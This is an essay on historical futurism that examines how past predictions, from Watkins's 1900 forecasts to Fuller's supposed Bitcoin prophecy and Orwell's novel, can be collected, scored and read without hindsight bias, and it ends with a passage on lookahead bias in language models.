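# Historical Futurism: Using Past Visions of the Future in Technology Planning

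## What it means to study past futures

Historical futurism is the study of how people in the past imagined the future, and the use of that record in planning today. It draws on the many predictions, stories, drawings and designs about dates that have since arrived. People who study them want to know what they can learn from an old vision about its time, whether it proved accurate, and how the result can help planners.

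In December 1900, the American journalist John Elfreth Watkins Jr. published "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years" in the Ladies' Home Journal. Watkins wrote that he had asked the most careful men in the country's institutions of science and learning each to forecast his own field up to 2001. The forecasts included wireless telephones that would let a husband in the middle of the Atlantic talk to his wife in Chicago, pneumatic tubes that would carry parcels to private houses, and strawberries as large as apples. Nicaragua was also expected to ask to join the United States after a great canal was completed.

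Much of what Watkins predicted reflects the world of 1900. He wrote that callers would reach any line without a "hello girl", the young woman who connected calls by hand at the telephone exchange, and he assumed his readers knew the term. His forecast about Nicaragua assumed that European powers still wanted land in Latin America, and that the people living there would respond by voting to join the United States.

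It takes more work to judge whether Watkins was right. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) compared his list with the world of 2000 and credited him with predicting colour photography, refrigerators and worldwide telephone calls. Other entries were half right. Watkins expected between 350 and 500 million people in America and its possessions, and the country had about 280 million. He thought Americans would live fifty years instead of thirty-five, but by the magazine's figures life expectancy was already 47.8 years in 1900 and reached 77 in 2000, so he had misjudged the present as well as the future. The magazine counted his prediction of home-delivered cooked meals as a clear failure, quoting him as far as "pneumatic tubes". The sentence in the Ladies' Home Journal goes on "or automobile wagons", and cars now deliver cooked meals to houses all over the country. The magazine also said that Watkins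 saw only improvement ahead, though he predicted guns that could destroy a city from twenty-five miles away.

Watkins's prediction about meals is the most instructive one for planners. He correctly predicted that households would buy cooked food delivered to their door, but he was right about only one of the two delivery methods he named. A city that had built a tube network because of the other would have spent a great deal of money for little benefit. This suggests keeping forecasts of what people will want separate from forecasts of the technology that will supply it. One article cannot establish such a rule, and Watkins sometimes misjudged what people would want, as when he predicted that the public would regard anyone unable to walk ten miles as a weakling. Rose (2007), in *The next (last) 100 Years*, observed that a single Watkins prediction could be partly right and partly wrong. Flying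 machines did become weapons, as he predicted, but they also took the passengers he thought trains and ships would keep.

### A loose label

"Historical futurism" is a convenient phrase rather than an established school. Even the historians' part of it, the study of the "historical future," is not yet an established field, according to Puttevils, Bischoff and colleagues (2024) in *State of the Field*. They observe that historians have long studied memory, and they complain of a "Babylonian tangle of concepts" in the existing work on the historical future.

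"Futurism" here means the sober attempt to think about what is coming. The novelist Bruce Sterling, in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Origins of Futurism*, dates its modern form to H. G. Wells's essays "Anticipations", from the start of the twentieth century. This sense of the word has nothing to do with Italian Futurism, an art movement. Potts (2018), in *Futurism, Futurology, Future Shock, Climate Change*, recounts that the poet F. T. Marinetti launched the movement on 20 February 1909 with a manifesto on the front page of the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro*. Marinetti loved speed and machines and was hostile to preserving the past, comparing museums to cemeteries and urging his followers to set fire to library shelves.

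Practitioners use several other names, with different emphases. "History of the future" is the usual one among historians, and the education-technology critic Audrey Watters uses it too. The writer Matt Novak prefers "paleofuture", which an EDUCAUSE essayist explains as covering past representations of the future. People who check old forecasts against events call this retrospective evaluation. Designers and futures researchers use "past-facing" futuring, a term from *Looking backward to the future* (Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman, 2021).

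### Who does it, and what they want

Historians care least about whether past predictions were accurate. Watters said she was less interested in whether a yearly series of education technology forecasts had come true than in what she could now learn from them about the history of the field. A PopMatters reviewer similarly concluded from Glenn Adamson's book *A Century of Tomorrows* that futurologists are a good guide to the crises of their own time.

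Most of this historical work descends from Reinhart Koselleck (1923–2006), a German historian of ideas. Koselleck distinguished a person's "space of experience", the past that is still alive in them, from their "horizon of expectation", which includes their hopes, fears and sense of what is coming. To study a "past future" in his sense, a historian chooses a moment in the past and reconstructs the future as people saw it then. Koselleck used these ideas to argue that between about 1750 and 1850 Western Europeans came to think of the future as open and theirs to shape, whereas medieval Christians had expected the end of the world. Puttevils and colleagues report that medievalists dispute this. Klaus Oschema, for example, points out that medieval people also had personal and social plans for the medium term and tried to influence how they turned out, partly through astrology.

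The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak (1907–1985) argued in a two-volume work of 1955, published in English as *The Image of the Future*, that a society's idealised images of the future pull it forward while its past pushes it from behind. According to the *Polak, Fred* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he tried to show that positive images of the future had preceded and accompanied every great period of social transformation, from classical Greece to the rise of parliamentary democracy. Bendor and colleagues think his aim valuable but note that other scholars have criticised the accuracy of his history. Even an accurate history would not show that the images caused the transformations, because confident societies may produce both.

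Polak has since become a subject of the kind of study he practised. In *Midwives of the future*, the historian Jenny Andersson places him among the post-war intellectuals whose ideas revived the future as a utopian category. Andersson treats prediction as a technology of power, which experts and states use to try to manage conflict and impose order on time, so she asks who made a forecast and what they hoped to do with it. Peter Bowler, whose book *A History of the Future* prompted a web feature in The Hedgehog Review (2018), follows the "prophets of progress" from H. G. Wells to Isaac Asimov.

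Some forecasters study past predictions to learn how accurate they were. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had to advise on grants whose results might take decades to show, so he began looking into the track record of long-range forecasting and planning in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he asked how accurate forecasts over ten years or more tend to be and how far anyone should rely on them. Most arguments he had seen were anecdotal. People who believed in long-range forecasting listed a few old predictions that now look prescient, and sceptics listed a few that failed badly.

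Many planners in companies, governments and city offices make decisions with the help of imagined alternative futures. Pierre Wack and his colleagues developed this method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s so that no single turn of events would catch the firm unprepared. In *The Janus Operation* (2026), the archaeologist Michael Shanks complains that futures studies, the academic and consulting field around this method, "has almost no past" because its practitioners treat history as a baseline to extend or a legacy to escape. Shanks is also a consultant, so he has a stake in this claim, and there are exceptions to it. Bendor and colleagues describe how Dennis List, building scenarios with participants in Indonesia, had them work with several versions of the past because he doubted that people in a globalised world share one past or even one present.

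### Four terms

A *past vision* is a prediction, story, image or design made in the past that depicts a later state of the world. A well-known example is *At School*, a card that the French illustrator Jean-Marc Côté drew in 1899 for a series about the year 2000. In it, a teacher feeds books into a machine while a boy turns the crank, and wires run from the machine to the heads of pupils sitting in rows. The card counts as a past vision even though it includes no probability or argument.

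A *forecast* is a statement that something will, or probably will, happen by or within a given time. For example, Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise by 55 per cent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Anyone with a reliable population figure for 2000 can check it.

A *scenario* describes a possible future for planning purposes, without predicting that it will happen. A transport planner might suppose that electric vehicles become abundant and then work out the consequences for factories, infrastructure and drivers. Planners have not made a false claim if the vehicles stay rare, and they can write several incompatible scenarios without contradicting themselves. Definitions of "forecasting" vary. Bendor and colleagues use the term for any systematic exploration of what may lie ahead, including scenarios, while Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary*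 limits it to exploring and predicting a "surprise-free" future.

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. For the population forecast of 1980 it is twenty years, and for Watkins about a hundred. (Koselleck's "horizon of expectation" instead means the whole range of what a person expects.) The length of the horizon matters when someone applies a result from one setting to another. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large study of forecasting skill, had horizons of one to six months, and Muehlhauser concludes that he can learn little from them about forecasts over ten years or more.

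### From an old document to a new plan

The full procedure has five steps: collect, read in context, score, explain and apply. A discussion that *Playboy* printed in July and August 1963 can serve as an example. The editors asked twelve science-fiction authors, including Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Ray Bradbury, what life would be like between 1984 and 2000.

Collecting means gathering past visions under a rule that does not favour the striking ones. The *Playboy* discussion is memorable because its contributors were famous and its errors are funny, and both are reasons to distrust it as a sample. A fairer collection would also include dull forecasts from the same year, such as those in government reports and trade journals.

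Reading in context means working out what the authors meant and what they could have known. Potts finds the Space Age's faith in technical progress in the discussion, an attitude that environmental worries began to erode in public debate in the early 1970s. Details that nobody thought to question are often good evidence for this kind of reading. The EDUCAUSE essayist coined "reverse anachronism" for a picture of the future that remains tied to the artist's own time, and *At School* has many examples, including the gears, the hand crank and the nineteenth-century clothes.

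The next step is to score each claim by comparing it with what happened. The *Playboy* predictions included space stations on the moon in the 1970s, three months' paid holiday a year by 2000 and an end to the need for sleep, and a scorer can mark all of these as misses. They also included the conquest of human diseases, but to score that claim, the scorer must first decide how many diseases had to be conquered, and how thoroughly.

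Explaining a past forecast means working out why it succeeded or failed. Potts's reading suggests a possible explanation for 1963, which is that the authors assumed technical progress would continue unhindered and that society would use its gains for leisure and space travel. This remains only a possibility until someone compares these authors with others who made forecasts in the same year without that assumption. Muehlhauser found that very few studies of forecasting let us infer with confidence which factors made the difference.

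A history course can stop at explaining past visions of the future. Macmillan's *Introduction to Thinking Through Sources 23*, a textbook chapter on "the future as history", asks students to consider the hopes and fears behind old visions, judge their accuracy and, in some cases, explain why they did or did not come about. A planner goes further by applying the explanation to a decision that is still open. For example, a city official considering a proposal for automated transport might ask whether it depends, like the predictions of 1963, on the public wanting whatever engineers can build.

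### Can the past say anything about the future?

Roberto Poli, a philosopher of anticipation, has denied that extending precedent can show what is coming. In a 2018 classification of foresight methods, he found none that looks at the future by focusing on the past. He thought this was "as it should be", since nobody had yet developed a method able to "intercept the future" in that way. The objection has force because a planner who extends precedent assumes that the causes behind it are still operating, and most needs a warning when they are not.

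Bendor and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "Poli has a point" and call foresight that relies exclusively on precedent notoriously erroneous. But they reply that prediction is only one purpose of futures studies, that explanation matters as much, and that past-facing exercises can also widen the range of options people take seriously. In their example, petrol engines did not have to prevail over electric vehicles, which could have entered the mainstream several times in the past. A planner who knows this can ask what a society of electric cars would have looked like (recasting) or what would have had to happen to produce a present that people would prefer (pastcasting), and may then consider more options for today's transport policy.

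The reply succeeds by judging the study of past futures on whether it widens the imagination, not on whether it improves predictions. A planner who has to decide how much of a budget to stake on a delivery date will want more than that. Retrospective evaluation offers a middle course that neither side discusses. If events of a certain kind have usually happened later than forecast, a planner can allow more time for the next one without claiming to know what will happen. That inference holds only if the new forecast resembles the old ones, and Sterling considers historical analogy "radically inaccurate yet also dangerously seductive". Muehlhauser ran into this difficulty at Open Philanthropy. Tetlock had carefully chosen the questions in an earlier study of expert judgement so that anyone could later settle the answers, while Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their forecasts quickly while filling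 in a grant form, and many were too imprecise to judge.

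## Where past visions are found and which ones survive

The lessons planners draw from old forecasts depend on which forecasts they see. Most reach them through anthologies, exhibitions and web pages, after someone has picked out the striking ones. The originals come from several kinds of source, and each is good evidence for some questions and poor evidence for others.

### Kinds of source

Expert reports are the easiest to check because they usually give a capability and a year. In 1969 the US Naval Supply Command received a forecast from a Delphi panel, a group of experts who answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) lists some of the results. The panel expected computers to interpret simple spoken sentences by 1975, and card readers to peak at 1,500 cards a minute by 1974 and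 then decline. Nearly everything on the list concerns equipment, which is what a supply command buys, so a historian learns what specialists expected of machines but little about how they thought people would live with them. Experts with a freer brief covered more subjects. In the forecasts for the next fifty years that the Institute of Radio Engineers published in 1962, Camras predicted home shopping, electronic payments, and pipelines that would carry food, drugs and fuel to consumers, similar to Watkins's pneumatic tubes.

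Magazines and newspapers let a historian follow one publication's expectations over decades. Popular Mechanics printed predictions from 1903 onwards, and the science-fiction author Greg Benford collected some of those up to 1970 in a picture book. Wang reviews the book in *Technological predictions* and quotes a 1938 plan to deliver newspapers by radio to a machine in the home and a 1950 article about life in 2000. In the article, old Mrs Underwood insists on sleeping under a comforter instead of an aerogel blanket and must expect the neighbours to talk about her. The passage is far more useful as evidence of how much conformity a magazine writer could take for granted in 1950 than as a forecast of bedding.

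Books give authors room to argue for their predictions. In the 1920s, a British series called To-Day and To-Morrow ran to more than a hundred volumes. Max Saunders, a professor of English who has studied them all, describes the series in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. In one volume, *Wireless Possibilities* (1924), Archibald Low wrote that "in a few years time" people would chat to friends in aeroplanes and in the street with a "pocket wireless set". He was right about the device but decades too early. Lists of successful predictions tend to quote only that sentence, so anyone who wants to know whether Low reasoned well or guessed well has to read the rest of the book.

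Pictures of the future usually come without the reasoning behind them. The cards called "En L'An 2000", the series that includes *At School*, are probably the most familiar, and they survived by luck. According to The Public Domain Review's *Lost Futures*, Armand Gervais, a toy manufacturer in Lyon, commissioned them for the Paris exhibition of 1900, and Côté and other artists drew at least seventy-eight. Gervais died in 1899 after printing a few sets, and the stock lay in his basement for about twenty-five years. James Gleick, quoted in Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2017), writes that a Paris antiques dealer then bought the stock, including a single proof set in pristine condition, and kept that set until 1978, when the Canadian writer Christopher Hyde came across the shop. Hyde took the cards to Isaac Asimov, who published them in 1986. Matt Novak wrote at Gizmodo that he first dated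 the cards to 1910, following the French national library, and corrected this to 1899 after reading Asimov's book.

Almost nobody saw these cards in 1900, so they are very weak evidence of what French people expected, though they do show what a commercial artist could imagine and a manufacturer hoped to sell. General Motors reached a far larger public with its 1956 Motorama show in New York, which included a "Kitchen of Tomorrow" with an ultrasonic dishwasher. *Kitchen technologies Promises and Alibis* reports that the show drew 275,316 visitors in six days and that more than 8 million people later saw the promotional film. A historian who wants to know which futures Americans had in mind in the late 1950s should give that film more weight than a prettier picture that almost nobody saw.

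Company films and world's fairs are advertisements, and it helps to read them as such. Monsanto made plastics, and in a film about its House of the Future, the narrator asks whether everything in the house is plastic and answers "Almost!" Philco-Ford, which made household electronics, released *Year 1999 A.D.* in 1967. As EDUCAUSE describes it, the film follows a family called the Shores through a day of screens, including "fingertip shopping" that looks much like online shopping.

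Architects and product designers have to settle details that a writer can skip. Ford's 1958 Nucleon was a design for a car with a small atomic reactor in the rear. How We Get To Next's *A Visual History of the Future* notes that the seats were placed as far from the reactor as possible, to leave room for shielding. The drawing alone therefore shows that the designers had thought about radiation and still considered the idea worth presenting.

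Science fiction is the hardest source to score because a writer need not believe in the future described. The Austrian film *1. April 2000*, released in 1952, shows the Allies still supervising Austria in 2000. The occupation ended in 1955, so the film was wrong as a forecast, but it is useful evidence of how occupation felt in 1952. Attribution can also be misleading. "In the Year 2889" appeared under Jules Verne's name in 1889, but scholars now think his son Michel wrote most of it. Fiction also matters, regardless of its accuracy, because some engineers have tried to build what they read about.

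### Hits, howlers and sampling frames

The believers' hits and the sceptics' howlers that Muehlhauser came across are both products of selection, which means that the chance of an item entering a collection depends on the very thing the collector wants to measure. The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let p be the share of all predictions that came true, h the chance that a collector keeps one that came true, and m the chance that the collector keeps one that failed. The share of hits in the collection is then

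ph / (ph + (1 − p)m)

If 30 in every 100 predictions came true, a collector three times as likely to keep a correct prediction as a wrong one would end up with a collection that is 56 per cent correct. A collector with the opposite bias would end up with 12.5 per cent. The collection shows the true 30 per cent only when correct and wrong predictions are equally likely to be kept, and a reader who has only the collection cannot work out how likely either kind was to be kept.

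Another weakness of howler lists is that their compilers define "prediction" loosely. One list in the New Statesman (2016) includes a 1995 remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, that he looked forward to the day his daughter would find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet. Berners-Lee gave no date and was plainly being playful, so a careful scorer would probably leave the remark out.

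Selection can also produce a pattern that looks like a finding. Wang concluded from Benford's book that most predictions made before 1950 had come true and most later ones had not, except those about communications. This may be right, but Benford chose the entries for what Wang calls a picture book without systematic rigour. A prediction from 1910 has also had 50 years longer to come true than one from 1960.

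The remedy is a sampling frame, a complete list of the items eligible for study, drawn up by a rule that ignores how the predictions turned out. The simplest is the whole run of one source, such as every issue of a magazine between two dates. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used such a frame when he graded a month of old discussions from the technology forum Hacker News. Saunders's reading of To-Day and To-Morrow has the same advantage, though he did not set out to score it. He found both Low's pocket wireless and Ernest Betts's 1928 claim that films would still be silent a hundred years later. He also found that no contributor had foreseen the electronic computer, even though one of them, H. Stafford Hatfield, thought the world needed a "mechanical brain". An anthology could not have shown this, because the computer might have been missing only from the editor's selection. MIT Technology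 Review's *A brief history of the future* (2020), for example, represents 120 years of the magazine's predictions with three extracts.

A whole run still reflects the taste of one publisher. A researcher can spread the risk by fixing a list of documents in advance, such as every technology forecast one agency commissioned in the 1960s, and then extracting every claim that meets a written definition. The navy's 1969 report would be included, even its dull material on card readers. The definition matters as much as the list, because a researcher who decides claim by claim what is "really" a forecast reintroduces selection bias. Carie Mullins's scored sample of forecasts, for example, came from a body of forecasting documents.

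A researcher can also start from a list of authors that someone else compiled for another purpose. The programmer Dan Luu used an existing list of well-known futurists, and the consultancy Arb Research scored the three writers whom science-fiction readers already called the "Big Three". This stops the researcher from picking favourites, but some selection bias remains, because a person may be on such a list today thanks to one spectacularly successful prediction.

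Elon University's archive of early internet predictions comes close to this last method and shows how hard it is to carry out. Janna Anderson, a professor there, led the work in 2003 with 65 undergraduates, according to the university's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. The team spent a month identifying 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s and eight months searching for their names in books, periodicals and search engines. But it also "took anything we saw" from anyone else between 1990 and 1995, and finished with more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The percentage of the archive's predictions that came true therefore can't be treated as the success rate of early internet forecasts in general.

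The archive is unlikely to be biased towards successful predictions, however, which is a great merit in a sample. The team did not grade the statements, because in 2003 it was too soon to know whether most of them would prove right. The archive also records the publication and date of each statement, so a later researcher could score everything it holds from, say, one magazine in one year, and would at least avoid picking which statements to score.

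### Predictions that nobody made

A sampling frame does not protect against false quotations. The best-known example is the statement that there is "a world market for maybe five computers", usually attributed to IBM head Thomas Watson and dated to 1943. Watson's biographer Kevin Maney searched for the line and did not find it in any speech, document or contemporary article. Maney also checked about half a dozen famous technology industry sayings for USA Today, and *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that only one was genuine.

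Shapiro, *Our Daily Bleg*, gives IBM's own explanation. In April 1953 Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders that the company had taken a paper plan for the IBM 701 to some twenty likely customers, expecting five orders, and had come back with eighteen. His autobiography later gave slightly different numbers, so even this account is a little uncertain. If it is roughly right, the famous blunder about a world market began as a cautious sales estimate for one very expensive scientific computer, and IBM learned on the same trip that the estimate was wrong. The story had grown by May 1965, when the German magazine Der Spiegel wrote that Watson had estimated the whole American economy would need at most five machines.

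Bell and Gray repeated the Watson prediction as fact in a serious attempt to forecast computing up to 2047. In a passage on how predictions go wrong, they write that Watson "predicted that only five computers were needed for the country". They cite a source there for the navy's 1969 forecast but none for Watson's. Bell also remarked, in a keynote for the fiftieth anniversary of the computing society ACM, that if Watson had said this in 1943 he would have been right for about ten years. A documented example of the error comes from Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who wrote in 1946 that one machine might well be enough for the whole country.

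The other favourite is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", supposedly the view of Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents, in 1899. In *A Patently False Patent Myth*, Sass (1989), a retired librarian, reports seeing it in a 1985 advertising campaign by the TRW Corporation and writing to ask for the source. TRW's advertising manager referred him to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) cited *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), by Chris Morgan and David Langford, which gave no source. A reader who found the line in all three places might have counted three independent sources, but two of them repeated the unsupported claim in the third. *Facts and Fallacies* is also the earliest place where Shapiro had found the Watson line.

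Sass then read Duell's 1899 report, in which Duell describes the growth in patents from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899 and asks Congress to help inventors by improving the patent system. According to Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, Duell expected in 1902 that the new century's inventions would make all earlier ones look "totally insignificant".

The story may have come from a rhetorical remark by an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth. He told Congress in 1843 that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end", but in the same report named the fields in which he expected more patents. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found a version in an 1883 New York journal about an unnamed examiner who had resigned from the Patent Office some forty years earlier, convinced that invention was finished, and taken up portrait painting.

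These cases suggest tracing each prediction to a dated original and excluding any that can't be traced. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* explains that Anderson's team took a similar approach, excluding statements without a clear date and keeping paper copies of the originals. The team also warns that reporters and editors may have altered what people said, so a genuine source can still contain an inexact quotation.

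### Whose futures are missing

Even a perfect sample of surviving visions contains only those that someone printed and someone else kept. In a Q&A for PBS's *Past Predictions*, Novak ties twentieth-century futurism to consumer culture. Companies used flying cars and jetpacks to sell goods, so many people saw them. Fewer people saw futures that challenged social or political norms, because companies did not use them to sell goods.

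How We Get To Next finds a complete lack of racial diversity in many of the best-known American images of the future. Publishers who included Black characters could face opposition. In 1953 the comic *Weird Fantasy* ended a story about segregated robots by revealing that the visiting astronaut was Black. The head of the industry's watchdog demanded the astronaut's removal, but the publisher refused. In 1964 the Brooklyn branch of the Congress of Racial Equality proposed to block the roads to the New York World's Fair with "stalled" cars. Its flier contrasted the "fantasy world of progress and abundance" in the official pavilions with the discrimination Black Americans faced, and the group demanded integrated employment and desegregated schools. Those demands describe a future just as the pavilions did, but a researcher who searches only for predictions will miss them.

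The treatment of women is the clearest case. In Nautilus, Tom Vanderbilt's *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* recounts a futurist's comment that a 1960s film about the office of the future did reasonably well on technology, such as fax machines, but showed no women. Offices already employed many women as typists and secretaries when the film was made. Philco-Ford's film did include a wife, who chose the shopping on her console while her husband paid for it on his.

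Scoring does not catch this kind of error. Someone who scores the office film claim by claim will give it credit for the fax machine and deduct nothing for the women, because the film made no claim about them. Anyone using an old vision for planning therefore also needs a list of the people and activities it leaves out. Housework would often be on that list. The sociologist Anne-Jorun Berg, quoted by e-flux, observed that the planners of the smart house promised central control of every function in the home, but that housework was not among the things the house would do.

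Afflictor's *Why Can’t People Imagine A Future Without Falling Into The Sexist Past?* quotes an essay in which the journalist Rose Eveleth reported that women made up about a third of the Association of Professional Futurists and 23 per cent of the World Future Society in 2015. These figures don't show who made a film in the 1960s, so they can't establish that the profession's membership was to blame. They also don't show whether a more mixed group would have imagined something different, although the older record gives some reason to think so. Dora Russell, one of the women who wrote for the To-Day and To-Morrow series, proposed in 1925 that women should receive wages for household work.

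The record is also geographically narrow. Harvard Design Magazine's *FAMILIA* repeats the scholar Ziauddin Sardar's complaint that the future "is defined in the image of the West", and visions from elsewhere often reach English-speaking readers as isolated curiosities. For example, EDUCAUSE reproduces a Japanese picture from 1969 in which robots beat pupils who give wrong answers, but one picture can't show what Japanese readers expected of their schools.

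The missing people sometimes did describe the future, but in places where collectors seldom look. Their versions can change the meaning of a familiar image. The meal in a pill now looks like a standard joke about food technology, but Gizmodo Australia found that some women at the turn of the twentieth century had imagined it as a liberation from drudgery. A collector who knows the pill only from cartoons will record it as a failed forecast about food and overlook these women's hope of being freed from cooking.

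## Reading an old prediction without hindsight

A collector who dismisses the prediction of a meal in a pill because people still cook is misreading it in light of a later fact. Most mistakes of this kind come from hindsight bias or presentism. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it. Presentism is judging the past by the standards and concerns of the present.

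### What knowing the outcome does

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's 1814 war against the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned only the four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true result, a different one for each group. Everyone then used the passage to estimate the probability of each outcome.

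In one of Fischhoff's experiments, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were not told how it ended gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six such comparisons, using four events, and in all 24 cases students who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

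The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a reader of an old magazine may take a sentence that nobody noticed at the time to be the point of the article.

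Fischhoff concedes that learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate. Someone who had studied several similar wars could reasonably learn from one more. He therefore asked a second group of students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of the uninformed group. A third group guessed what students who had not been told the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Historians attempt this third task when they reconstruct what someone in 1900 could have expected.

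The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. A 2021 study with 890 participants replicated the second experiment, but the entry records the other two attempts, including one from 2025, as failures. The 10.8-point figure may not apply to other material. Fischhoff also reports support from a different kind of study, in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Forecasters who grade themselves from memory run the same risk. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds that people who find the past unsurprising may expect too few surprises in the future.

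Hindsight distorts a reader's sense of what was likely, while presentism distorts their sense of what the words meant and how good the reasoning was. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) mentions a 1913 description of sunrise on the Moon that is full of rich colours, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. The description looks like a blunder by today's standards, but in 1913 it was a reasonable guess based on the only sunrises anyone had seen. A planner needs to know whether better evidence or better reasoning would have prevented an error.

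Presentism can also lead to misleading praise. When Dora Russell proposed wages for housework in 1925, British feminists were already arguing about state payments to mothers, and calling her ahead of her time hides that debate. Readers can avoid presentism and still criticize old predictions, since people in the 1960s could already have objected to the office film that showed no women.

### Did Buckminster Fuller predict Bitcoin?

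Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer and lecturer, best known for promoting the geodesic dome. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts often credit him with predicting Bitcoin, the digital currency that began in 2009, because he connected money with energy. Bitcoin relies on "proof of work", a contest in which computers use large amounts of electricity to guess the solution to a puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared record and receives new coins.

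Digital Money Box's *A Look at How Buckminster Fuller Predicted Bitcoin* quotes an interview with Fuller that it dates to 1967. In it, Fuller speaks of a coming "scientific accounting system" of wealth and says that wealth is energy. The article prints the quotation twice, and Fuller expects the system by 2000 AD in one version and by 2018 in the other. The second version looks like a later alteration, because few people in 1967 would have picked 2018, which falls soon after Bitcoin's price boom of late 2017. The article also describes Fuller as talking about a new currency, but the words it quotes are about accounting.

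The longer source is Fuller's book *Critical Path* (1981). An extract on the website of GENI, an organisation that promotes a global electricity network, opens with Fuller's prediction that before the end of the 1980s the prestige of computers, which he thought politically unbiased, would bring about a single worldwide electricity grid. The grid would supply anyone, anywhere, at the same rate, so people could state the cost of all goods in kilowatt-hours. Fuller expected kilowatt-hours to replace existing currencies, which he disliked because people gambled on them and the powerful manipulated them.

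In the text, energy accounting follows from the grid, which nobody built. The part of the prediction with a date failed, and the rest describes something very unlike Bitcoin. In Fuller's system, a price would measure the energy used to make a thing. The price of a bitcoin depends on what buyers will pay that day, which is the gambling on opinion he wanted to end. Bitcoin's rules also cap the number of coins at 21 million, whereas Fuller thought in terms of abundance. When High Times asked about the book's remark that four billion billionaires were living on Earth, he explained that he meant real wealth, the capacity to support human life.

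Readers in 1981 had lived through two oil crises and high inflation, and the United States had stopped exchanging dollars for gold with foreign governments ten years earlier. They could already have known the idea of energy as money. The American Technocracy movement had proposed energy certificates in the 1930s, and according to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, its co-founder Bob Swann proposed energy as a universal measure of value in a 1974 essay. These readers would have seen the passage as another proposal for reforming money during an energy shortage, though with an unusually ambitious grid. It looks like a prediction of Bitcoin only if a reader already has Bitcoin in mind and keeps the word "energy" while ignoring the grid, the common rate and the abundance. The passage probably appeals to Bitcoin's supporters because they share Fuller's grievance against money controlled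 by powerful institutions.

### Who was speaking, and was it a prediction?

Before scoring an old text, a historian asks who was speaking, to whom, and what they wanted to sell or warn against. Fuller was campaigning for a world grid, so his date was partly meant to recruit readers to the cause. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and communicate through a machine, was by his own account a reaction against H. G. Wells's visions of a perfected future. Commenters in a Hacker News thread have since found Zoom fatigue, language models and even the attacks of 11 September 2001 in it. Forster did write about isolation, as part of his quarrel with Wells, but the commenters read the attacks into the story, one of them on the basis of a crashing airship.

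The historian also asks whether the author meant to predict anything. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote a book about the year 2000 but denied that it was a prediction. The most famous case is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the surviving manuscript, Orwell set the story first in 1980, then in 1982 and finally in 1984, so the year in the title was hardly a considered forecast.

The novel came out in June 1949, and much of it would have been familiar to its first British readers. They still had rationing, and Londoners remembered the German rockets of 1944 and 1945, which reappear in the book as "rocket bombs". Orwell had written wartime propaganda for the BBC. He told his publisher that the idea of a world split between great powers had come to him after Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin met at the Tehran conference in 1943. When some American newspapers treated the book as an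 attack on the British Labour government, he said in a statement that he did not believe such a society would necessarily arrive, but that something resembling it could.

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party uses telescreens to watch its own members in their homes, much as Stalin's police watched party members during the purges of the 1930s. Most of the "proles", who make up 85 per cent of the population, have no telescreen. Many readers now match the telescreen with the smartphone or the security camera, but crediting Orwell with foreseeing mass surveillance overlooks whom he was writing about. Scoring the novel's predictions would be of little use to a planner in any case, because a warning that does not come true may have been mistaken or may have been heeded.

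### Hindsight in language models

Fischhoff's students could not ignore a known outcome when he asked them to. Researchers have found a similar problem with language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A model trained on today's internet was trained on accounts of how past events turned out. If someone uses it to "predict" one of those events, it may do well because its training text included the outcome, a problem called lookahead bias.

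Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give a precise definition. They divide an outcome into the part that someone could have predicted from the information available at the time and a remainder, ε, that nobody could. Lookahead bias is present when

Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0

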